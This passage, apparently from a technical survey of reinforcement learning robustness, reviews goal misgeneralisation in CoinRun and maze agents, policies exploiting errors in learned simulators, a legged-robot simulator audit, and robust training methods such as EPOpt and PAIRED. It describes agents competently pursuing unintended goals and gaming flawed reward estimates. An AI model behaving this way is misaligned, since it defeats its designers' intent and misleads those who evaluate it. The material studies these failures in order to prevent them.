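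The Pong result is the clearest evidence that agents rely on a cue that holds only in training. In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to fight the monkeys for points rather than rescue the young kangaroo, so removing the monkeys also removed a source of reward. The Star Gunner scores show that some agents do benefit when a game gets easier.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the designer rewarded. This differs from the failure in Amidar, where an agent that stands still has visibly lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, then moved it to random reachable positions. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained in mazes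 with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was.

The wrong goal can also be something that was useful in training. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

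To distinguish the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues use a low-scoring agent's path to calculate how likely it is that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so it is more useful as a definition than as a practical test.

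Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice because the behaviour looks purposeful and the score can stay respectable. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect them without seeking them. The difference between the two agents may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

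Looking inside the agent does not reliably reveal the problem. Blüml and colleagues found that maps of the image regions that influence a PPO agent in Pong highlight the ball as well as both paddles, which suggests that the agent tracks the ball. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. But when they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

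Competence also makes a policy with the wrong goal more dangerous, because the policy can then bring about outcomes that a confused policy, which mostly causes accidents, would never reach.

### Backgrounds, lighting and camera angles

A feature that never changes in training can cause failures in a new environment even if it predicts nothing. If the background is always the same, training doesn't teach the network to ignore it, and a new background may change the network's output in unintended ways.

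*VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) trained agents in clean simulated scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual distraction, such as new backgrounds and lighting, while keeping the physics and tasks the same. One of the methods tested, TD-MPC2, compresses each image into a short code and plans with a learned simulator that predicts future codes. A distraction distorts the first code, and the error grows as the simulator predicts further ahead.

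The usual remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images while keeping the rewards the same. VIGOR extends TD-MPC2 by training its learned simulator to predict the same future codes from a strongly altered image as from a slightly shifted one. When distractions were present, this raised the average return from 599 to 778 on a set of movement tasks and from 40 to 132 on robot-arm tasks. The best competing method reached 752 and 92.

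More augmentation is not always better. When Park and colleagues strongly altered every training image, the agents reached only 48% of VIGOR's return on two movement tasks. On two robot-arm tasks, agents trained with only slight shifts did worst, reaching 47% of VIGOR's return. Camera rotation remained difficult even for VIGOR.

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, alter the network's internal representation instead of the image. In a simple platform game, they found that new backgrounds shifted this representation mostly along directions in which it already varied during training. The ten most important directions accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average representation. Adding noise along these kinds of directions during training raised the peak return under changed visuals by up to 20%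 compared with PPO, whereas adding equal noise in every direction made the results worse. The benefit shrank when they inverted the colours or combined several changes.

Both methods require someone to judge which differences are irrelevant. This is easy for wallpaper but harder for the maze with the yellow line, where randomising colours would have been right only if shape mattered and colour didn't.

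### Separating the cue from the cause

The most direct remedy is to include training contexts in which the cue and the actual cause of reward do not occur together. A few such contexts may be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation and kept using location as a cue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

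*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent this reliance. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of training levels. A policy that fails completely in those levels but is perfect in the rest still averages 0.99. Training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best possible return would therefore accept this one, even though its return would be 0 in a setting where the coin is always elsewhere. The argument proves that such a policy can be accepted, but not that training will produce it, so the argument is compatible with the 2% result.

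Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training instead on the levels where the policy has the highest regret. A policy that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so training concentrates on those levels until the behaviour changes. The researchers prove that near-optimal training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralisation under any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the simulator can produce levels that reveal the problem and that the reward is correct in them. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels but still sometimes failed.

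Random actions during training can separate a cue from a cause even when nobody knows what the cue is. Starting each training episode with 50 random moves almost doubled the Amidar agent's score in the states it could not normally reach. In Frozen T-Maze, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones kept PPO from failing on the ice. Random actions were not always enough in another of Suau and colleagues' mazes, where the agent picks up a key near the start and then walks to a door. This may be because an agent that sometimes acts at random still usually has the key by the time it nears the door. Random actions are also unacceptable where mistakes hurt people, so this remedy belongs in simulators.

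Removing a suspect input, such as a game clock or a background, works if the policy does not need it. This is not possible in Frozen T-Maze, because the misleading cue is the agent's location, which the agent needs to navigate. Giving the agent a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels removes many visual cues at once, but it keeps cues that are themselves objects, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. Blüml and colleagues found that agents with such inputs coped well with changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance.

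A causal representation would keep the features that determine rewards and transitions under intervention, and drop those that merely accompany them. Suau and colleagues suggest this as a direction for future research, but note that a representation that remains valid outside the agent's usual trajectories is typically intractable to compute. A causal method also needs information beyond correlations. If the cue and the cause always occur together in the data, somebody has to supply the distinction from prior knowledge or create a case in which they differ. In a simulator, creating such a case can be as easy as moving a coin or varying the share of infected people who get tested. With records of past decisions, it may be impossible. For example, if every patient who received one drug also received another, nobody can tell from the records which of them worked.

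## How training exploits errors in a simulator

The agents' training scores in CoinRun and the mazes were accurate, but a score from a simulator of an epidemic or a robot can be wrong, because the simulator can predict outcomes that would not happen in reality. Training makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator's errors raise its score. This is called model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central weakness of methods that learn a simulator and then train a policy in it.

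Suppose somebody trained a policy on year-long epidemics in Chen and Zilka's simulator, which assumes permanent immunity. An early wave of infections would leave much of the simulated population immune until the year ended, so the policy could earn a high return by letting the wave run and keeping everything open afterwards. If real immunity fades after a few months, the same plan leads to a second wave.

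No step of the training loop detects when the simulator overrates an action's outcome. As the policy becomes more likely to take that action, it returns to the same states more often and learns to get more reward from them. It also learns to avoid states that the simulator underrates. So even if the simulator's errors average zero over all states, it is likely to overrate outcomes in the states where a trained policy ends up.

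*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. A simulator is exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) but J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

A simulator that overstates every return by 20 points still ranks all policies correctly, so the error doesn't affect which one training selects. Smaller errors can affect the selection. If two policies would really return −30 and −32 but the simulator gives −33 and −31, training selects the worse one.

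The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a simulator must reverse the order of at least one pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. This remains true among policies that are close to optimal. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. The reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never come across it, so the practical question is how large the reversals can be.

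### The best of many candidates looks too good

The selected policy's score can be too high even when the errors favour no particular policy. Suppose that many policies are equally good and that each one's score is its true return plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. The table shows how much its score exceeds its true return on average. In the last column, the true returns also vary between policies, with a standard deviation of 1.

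| Candidates | Excess if all are equally good | Excess if true returns vary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

When true returns vary as much as the errors do, half of the highest-scoring policy's lead over the average is real. That policy is still the right one to pick, but its score is a poor forecast of its true return. Policies from the same training run are similar, so their errors overlap and the top score overestimates the return by less than it would with the same number of independent candidates. But training also compares many policies and moves towards higher scores instead of sampling at random, and both of these increase the overestimate.

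Statisticians call this selection effect the optimiser's curse, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) cites a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler for it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) applies it to robots that train in simulators with uncertain physical constants. The developer draws a limited number of settings for these constants and looks for the policy with the highest average return over them. For any policy chosen in advance, that average is correct in expectation. The highest average is at least as high as the average of the truly best policy, so in expectation it is at least as high as that policy's true return. This upward bias shrinks or stays the same as the developer adds settings, but the extra settings help only with errors in the constants, not with errors that all the settings share.

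The size of the effect varies. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examined rules for allocating a limited number of treatments. Evaluating a rule on the data it had learned from overstated its value by 6.9% on one dataset and 23.6% on another, but not on two others. In the simulations of *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the overstatement was moderate with two prediction methods and extreme with a third. Evaluating on resampled versions of the same data did not reliably remove it.

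### How small errors add up

*World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, warns that small one-step errors can accumulate over a rollout and distort estimates of long-term return.

The simulation lemma limits how far they can distort it. Let V_real(s) and V_sim(s) be the policy's expected return from state s in reality and in the simulator, with the same rewards, between 0 and R_max, in both. Let D be the L1 transition error: for a given state and action, take the difference between the real and the simulated probability of each possible next state, and add up the absolute differences. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, state the lemma as

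(1 − γ)² · mean |V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ · R_max · mean D,

where both means are over the states that the policy visits in reality in the long run. The proof is short:

1. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the two values can differ only in what follows. Either the next states have different probabilities, or the same next state has a different value.
2. No state is worth more than R_max/(1 − γ). The difference in probabilities therefore contributes at most γ · D · R_max/(1 − γ).
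3. The difference in value contributes γ times the value error at the next state. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so its mean error is the same too.
4. The mean error is therefore at most γ times itself plus γ · R_max · mean D/(1 − γ). Collecting the error on the left and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no return can exceed 100. A mean transition error of 0.001, which means that the simulator sends only one step in 2,000 to the wrong state, allows a mean value error of 9.9. A transition error of 0.01 allows a value error of 99, almost the whole range. With γ = 0.9, the same two transition errors allow value errors of only 0.09 and 0.9, out of a maximum return of 10.

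These are upper limits, and the actual error can be much smaller. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a tighter bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, it has a 0.05% chance of falling at each step, and its simulator leaves out falls. The transition error is 0.001 while the robot is upright. The simulated return is 100 and the real one is 95.3, a gap of 4.7. If the chance of falling is 0.5%, the transition error is still only 0.01, but the real return is 66.9 and the gap is 33, about a third of the simulated return. These are the largest gaps possible for a simulator with the same maximum error in every state, so the simple lemma overstates the worst case by a factor of two to three here.

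*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter bound to calculate a safe planning horizon, measured as 1/(1 − γ). Suppose we can tolerate a reversal of up to 1 point, the most the policy can earn in one step. If the transition error is at most 0.001 for every state and action, the safe horizon is about 46 steps. If the error is at most 0.01, the horizon is about 15 steps. If each step is a day, 15 steps is about two weeks, too short to judge most decisions about an epidemic.

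### Accurate about the wrong states

The simulation lemma uses the simulator's mean error over the states that the new policy will visit in reality, and nobody can sample those states before the policy is in use. Developers usually report accuracy on recorded data, which covers the states that some earlier policy visited. A simulator can be very accurate on those states and still have a large error on the ones the new policy will visit.

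Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, measure the mismatch with a coverage constant κ, the maximum ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a given state to how often that state and action occur together in the data. Their upper bound on the value error is proportional to κ, so for the same accuracy on the data, the guarantee is 50 times weaker when κ is 50 than when it is 1. There is no guarantee if the policy takes an action in a state where the data never show it. For example, an epidemic policy that closes schools while infections are still rare would have no guarantee if every recorded closure came after infections had become common.

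New data do not necessarily correct a simulator's errors. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulator that was calibrated once, before the real system changed. In its example, a shop keeps placing its usual orders and sells out, so its sales records don't show whether customers would have bought more. If demand has grown, recalibrating on these sales may never reveal that a larger order is now better, because the current policy never places one.

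Somebody then has to try actions that the policy does not recommend. Parikh and colleagues compare trying them on every unit with running a randomised experiment on a sample of units for a fixed period. The experiment is preferable when a wrong action is expensive and the system may not have changed. If it has not changed, either trial costs something and gains nothing. In their simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap.

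### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

The most detailed recent evidence on model exploitation comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), which examines a published neural-network simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained policies inside several versions of it, and tested them in a separate physics simulator that he had built by hand. The policy that the original simulator's developers released walked well in the hand-built simulator, falling in 1 of 80 episodes.

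The public training data consist of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh trained three simulators on this recording and one policy in each. The policies earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' own released simulator. In the physics simulator, all three fell in every one of their 80 episodes, while the policy from the developers' simulator, which had the lowest simulated return, fell in 10%.

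At most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall. The part of the network that predicts falls had no examples of falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true movements just before a fall, they predicted it in only 0 to 12% of cases. The policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, and the simulators had not learned that a robot lurching in those states would fall.

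Singh also found that accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to accuracy over a rollout. The first row of the table compares simulators trained to predict one step ahead with simulators trained on eight steps of their own predictions. A value above 1 means one-step training gave the larger error. The second row shows a simulator's skill after Singh removed 30% of its weights. Skill is the simulator's advantage over a forecast that nothing changes, so a negative value means the simulator did worse than that forecast. Training a policy uses rollouts of 100 steps, which is two seconds of walking.

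| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with one-step training, relative to eight-step training | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Skill kept after removing 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

One-step training looks better in the first column because the test supplies the true current state for each prediction. In a rollout, the simulator predicts from its own slightly wrong states, which are absent from one-step training.

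In the last experiment, Singh started from the developers' simulator, which did produce walking policies, and trained it further on data from the physics simulator. He tested 18 copies saved at different stages. All 18 predicted the physics one and eight steps ahead better than the original did, but 13 produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause failure. Only two copies were more accurate than the original at predicting 100 steps ahead, the range that policy training uses, and most were worse. This may partly explain the failures, but the planned test of whether 100-step error predicts walking was inconclusive.

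Singh does not claim to know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. The policies may have exploited errors in the simulators. Another possible cause is the penalty that policy training subtracts from the reward where a simulator's internal predictions disagree. The simulators' extra training increased this disagreement in most copies, which could have made walking harder to learn. The best way to rank the simulators was to run the developers' policy inside each one and see how well it walked. This ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained there, while short-range error ranked the simulators partly in reverse. But this check needs a policy that people already trust, and it may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original.

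The audit shows that a simulator can pass the usual accuracy checks and still be useless for training, but it doesn't show how often learned simulators fail this way. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and it used no hardware. The policies trained only briefly, and even the best in the main comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes.

### Shorter rollouts

One way to limit errors that grow along a simulated rollout is to keep the rollout short. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a 2019 method called MBPO, which starts short rollouts from states that really occurred.

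However, a short rollout cannot show delayed effects. A five-day rollout would not show hospitals filling three weeks after schools reopen. The algorithm must estimate the return after the last simulated step some other way, and that estimate can also be wrong.

Replanning can also limit the damage from simulator errors. A controller plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested this on a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright. Predicted and actual returns were close across three random seeds with ten episodes each, which suggests that the controller was not exploiting its learned simulator. The test covered only one task, and the controller could observe the new state after every action. A robot can get such feedback 50 times a second, but a health ministry may wait weeks to see the effect of a closure.

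### Penalties for uncertainty

A different approach is to keep the policy away from states where the simulator is unreliable. Developers train an ensemble, which is several networks fitted to the same data, and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign that data are scarce. Two widely used methods for learning from recorded data build on this idea, as *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward,

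r_penalised = r − λ · u,

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has 8 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the scores are 7 and 7.5, so the safer action wins. MOReL instead moves the rollout into a state with no way out whenever a transition is too uncertain, so the policy learns to stay clear of such transitions.

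Both depend on the uncertainty estimate, and Singh's audit tested one. The developers' simulator makes five predictions at each step and uses their spread as the uncertainty. The spread was good at ranking errors. At 100 steps it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. But it was much too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, where a correct estimate would include 68%. (The simulator's original training data are unknown and may have included the test recordings.)

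To cover 68% of outcomes, the spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. A larger λ could compensate for a constant factor, but because this one grows, a λ that is right early in a rollout is too weak later. One cause is that the five predictions share most of their network's parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but their spread was still far too small.

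Networks trained on the same incomplete recording can also make the same error. If the recording contains no falls, they may all predict that the robot stays upright in situations where it would fall. Because their predictions agree, the penalty is then close to zero and does little to steer the policy away from those situations.

A penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps of physics data, including noisy and random movements. Its internal predictions disagreed more, and with the same λ, the penalty for walking outweighed the reward. The policy learned to end its simulated episodes immediately, which cut their length from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the failure to his own design mistakes, such as training the simulator too briefly, but the example shows that a λ that works in one simulator may not work in another.

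A more basic limitation of using these methods for recommendations is that a policy avoiding everything uncertain stays close to what people have already tried. That caution is sensible when a mistake could kill someone, but it makes the policy unlikely to discover that an untried measure works better.

### Training the simulator against the policy

Standard training minimises a simulator's average prediction error. Dann and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal, because a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator that minimises

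max over π of |V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)|,

the largest value error that any policy could expose. Nobody can check every policy, so they train a second one to find the errors:

1. Fit the simulator to the data collected so far.
2. Train an error-seeking policy whose reward at each step is the simulator's estimated prediction error.
3. Run that policy in the real environment and record what happens.
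4. Add the new data and fit the simulator again.

If values change smoothly from state to state, the largest value error is provably at most a constant times the highest return that an error-seeking policy can earn. So once such a policy can find little error, no other policy can gain much from the simulator's errors.

In five control tasks, this method reduced the prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In the simplest task, the error in the sensitive region fell by more than half, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. Part of the gain comes from having new data, since the standard simulator was trained only on an initial dataset that deliberately contained few sensitive states.

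A second experiment is more informative because each method collected its own million steps of data. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. With their method, the policies came close to the best possible return in all four tasks. With a standard simulator whose data came from a reward-seeking policy, they failed in three of the four. But the "real" environment was also a physics simulator, where a million steps are easy to collect and a fall harms no one. With patients, step 3 would mean choosing treatments because their outcomes are hard to predict.

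*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works from existing records instead. It addresses the ranking problem, in which a small error in predicted rewards can make a worse action look better than the alternative. During training, an adversary weights the simulator's errors on different actions to make their weighted total as large as possible, and the simulator learns to reduce that total. The paper describes this as focusing on errors that matter for decisions, but the formula gives more weight to actions with large errors and has no term for whether an error changes the ranking.

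The system also changes the policy's training by generating a group of slightly altered versions of each state. The policy chooses an action in each version, and training makes an action more probable if its predicted reward is above the group's average. This is meant to avoid the excessive caution of a worst-case penalty, since a risky action can still become more probable if its predicted reward is high enough.

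Cao and colleagues tested the method on three supply-chain datasets, scoring decisions by profit and on-time delivery on a scale from 0 to 2. On the largest dataset, adding noise to the inputs lowered the method's score from 1.1232 to 1.1222, whereas the score of an earlier method, Sim2Dec, fell from 1.1034 to 1.0342. In the worst 5% of cases with noise, the new method scored 0.61 and Sim2Dec scored 0.53. These results show that the decisions are stable when the inputs are noisy, but they are much weaker evidence about exploitation, because Cao and colleagues define robustness by the simulator's own predicted rewards. If the simulator overrates a shipping option with and without noise, a policy that always chooses that option can pass the test.

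### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo and colleagues use the simulator as a control variate, a statistical tool for reducing the effect of chance in a small sample, instead of treating simulated outcomes as real. Mixing real and simulated data is common and often works, but the simulator's errors bias the estimated returns.

Suppose a policy has an average return of 52 over 20 real episodes. In the simulator, it averages 60 from the same 20 starting situations and 57 over thousands of situations. The 20 situations were apparently 3 points easier than usual, so the corrected estimate of the policy's real average return is 49. If the simulator overstated every return by another 10 points, the simulated averages would be 70 and 67, and the correction would still be 3 points.

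The full method applies this idea to each training update. In principle, it adds no bias however wrong the simulator is, but this requires knowing how often the policy visits each state in reality relative to the simulator. On standard robot-control tasks, it matched or outperformed the alternatives, including mixing. The correction is less useful when the simulator is bad, because the simulated results no longer vary in step with the real ones. The method also needs real outcomes from situations like those the policy will face, because without them there is no real average to correct.

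## Training methods meant to produce robust policies

Real outcomes are often too scarce to correct a simulator's errors, so many developers train a policy in many versions of the simulator, hoping that one that performs well in all of them will also perform well in reality. Unlike uncertainty penalties, the methods in this section change which contexts the policy trains in or how heavily its results in each context are weighted.

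### Averaging over many contexts

Domain randomisation draws a new context c for every episode from a distribution p chosen by the developer. Training then maximises

mean of J(π, c) over contexts c drawn from p.

With domain randomization, an epidemic simulator might draw the infection rate from a range of 0.2 to 0.6 per day. The rest of the training loop stays the same, so the method is easy to add.

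*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of varying physical parameters during training on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. When mass, friction, joint damping and inertia all varied in training, the average return across a grid of test settings rose from 1,710 to 3,224, but a tenth of the returns were below 1,354.

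Random sampling can also miss structured contexts, as probably happened with the Sokoban levels. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in grids with randomly placed blocks. Such blocks almost never form a maze, and the agents failed every trial in two hand-designed mazes.

### The worst fraction of contexts

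EPOpt, the method that Rajeswaran and colleagues propose, ignores the contexts in which the policy already does well. It maximises

mean of J(π, c) over contexts where J(π, c) ≤ q,

where q is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of contexts. This quantity is the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

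For each update, the algorithm draws 240 contexts and runs one episode in each. With ε = 0.1, it keeps the 24 episodes with the lowest returns and learns only from those. Doing this from the start made training unstable, probably because a policy also needs good episodes to learn which actions work. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and only the lowest-return episodes for the next 100. The table shows the returns of the hopping robot.

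| Episodes used in training | Mean | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed context | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is worthwhile if a fall is expensive. The benefit depends on ε, however. Training on the worst half did not help, and training on the worst 5% gave a lower mean and 10th percentile than training on the worst 10%. The algorithm also ranks episodes rather than contexts, so an unlucky episode in an easy context can take the place of one from a hard context.

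### The worst case at every step

Robust Markov decision processes drop the probabilities altogether. The designer specifies a set F of possible dynamics, and the aim is to find

max over π of min over P in F of the expected return of π under P.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, trace this approach to 2005 papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, among others. For an arbitrary set F the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It becomes tractable under an assumption called rectangularity, which allows the worst case to be chosen separately for each state and action. The value of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

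V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in F(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ],

where F(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The ordinary Bellman equation has one known distribution in place of the minimum. To solve the robust version, an algorithm starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

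Rectangularity can make a policy too cautious. Suppose that a treatment lasts two weeks and earns 1 point for each week in which the patient improves. With drug A, the chance of improvement is 0.9 in one week and 0.3 in the other, but nobody knows which week has the higher chance. The expected total is 1.2 either way. With drug B, the chance is 0.4 in both weeks, for an expected total of 0.8. A rectangular set must also include the case where drug A's chance is 0.3 in both weeks, which gives an expected total of 0.6. The robust policy therefore chooses drug B, although drug A is better in both cases that can occur.

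*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes less conservative versions. Some use sets that link the dynamics of different states, which could rule out two bad weeks in this example. Others keep some information about how likely the different dynamics are and guard only against errors in those probabilities.

The set also has to exclude dynamics that make no sense. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) first let a neural network represent the worst-case dynamics for a cart balancing a pole, but the network produced transitions in which the pole's angle changed and its angular velocity did not. They then varied only the settings of a physics simulator, within a limited distance of a reference version. This distance multiplies the size of an error by its probability, so the worst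 case can include frequent small errors or rare large ones, but not frequent large ones.

### Training against an opponent

Listing every way in which a simulator might be wrong is impractical. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use physical forces as a substitute for the list. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force against the direction of motion. They train a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot at chosen points such as its feet. With μ for the robot's policy and ν for the adversary's, the objective is

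max over μ of min over ν of the expected return of μ when ν applies the forces.

The robot's policy learns for some updates while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. An adversary that never changed would not be enough, because the robot could learn to withstand only its particular pushes.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. On four walking, hopping and swimming tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training, even in tests without disturbances. The developer must decide how strong the adversary can be, because a weak one adds little and one that is too strong can make the task impossible. Dennis and colleagues saw this with a hopping robot. They raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 training iterations, and once it was at full strength,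 the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there.

### Why worst-case training can be overcautious

A context in which no policy can succeed can still determine which policy a worst-case method selects, even though policies learn nothing from it. The returns below are invented. In the "hopeless" epidemic, hospitals fail whatever anyone does.

| | Mild | Severe | Hopeless | Worst return | Largest regret |
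|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | −5 | −30 | −100 | | |
| Strict from the first day | −30 | −35 | −100 | −100 | 25 |
| Respond to admissions | −8 | −45 | −101 | −101 | 15 |

The worst-case rule prefers strict measures from the first day because they save one point in the hopeless epidemic, even though they cost 22 points in the mild one. Regret compares each return with the best achievable return in the same context, so it is close to zero for both policies in the hopeless epidemic. Minimising the largest regret favours the policy that responds to admissions. (The same rule can also help people choose between finished recommendations.)

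Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. They assume that the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes and among failures, and that some policy succeeds in every context where success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because its return and the best achievable return are either both successes or both failures. A policy that fails in a solvable context has a regret there at least as large as the gap. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

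### Generating contexts by regret

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second policy that learns alongside the main one:

1. A generator, which is also a trained network, builds an environment by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. Both policies play several episodes in it.
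3. The estimated regret is the second policy's best return minus the main policy's average return.
4. The generator and the second policy train to increase this difference, and the main policy trains to reduce it.

If a maze has no solution, both policies fail and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second policy solves and the main policy does not. When policies get more reward for solving a maze faster, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest of these mazes, so the difficulty rises gradually as the main policy improves. One weakness is that the generator also gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither policy can solve yet.

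In the two hand-designed mazes mentioned earlier, the PAIRED policy did clearly better than policies trained against a worst-case generator, but it still failed in most trials. It succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for the others.

Later methods replaced the second policy with estimates of regret that take less computation, but these turned out to be unreliable. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates in a robot navigation task. One did not correlate with how much the policy could still learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. Policies therefore spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Training on the true regret worked well in simple settings where the researchers could compute it, so the fault lies in the estimates rather than in training on regret.

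Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level. The score is 0.25 for a level the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. Their method regularly tests the policy on thousands of random levels and trains it on a mix of the highest-scoring ones and new random levels. It outperformed domain randomisation and the leading regret-based methods in four environments, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the score. But a solvable level that the policy always fails also scores 0, so the selection could miss a rare and dangerous context.

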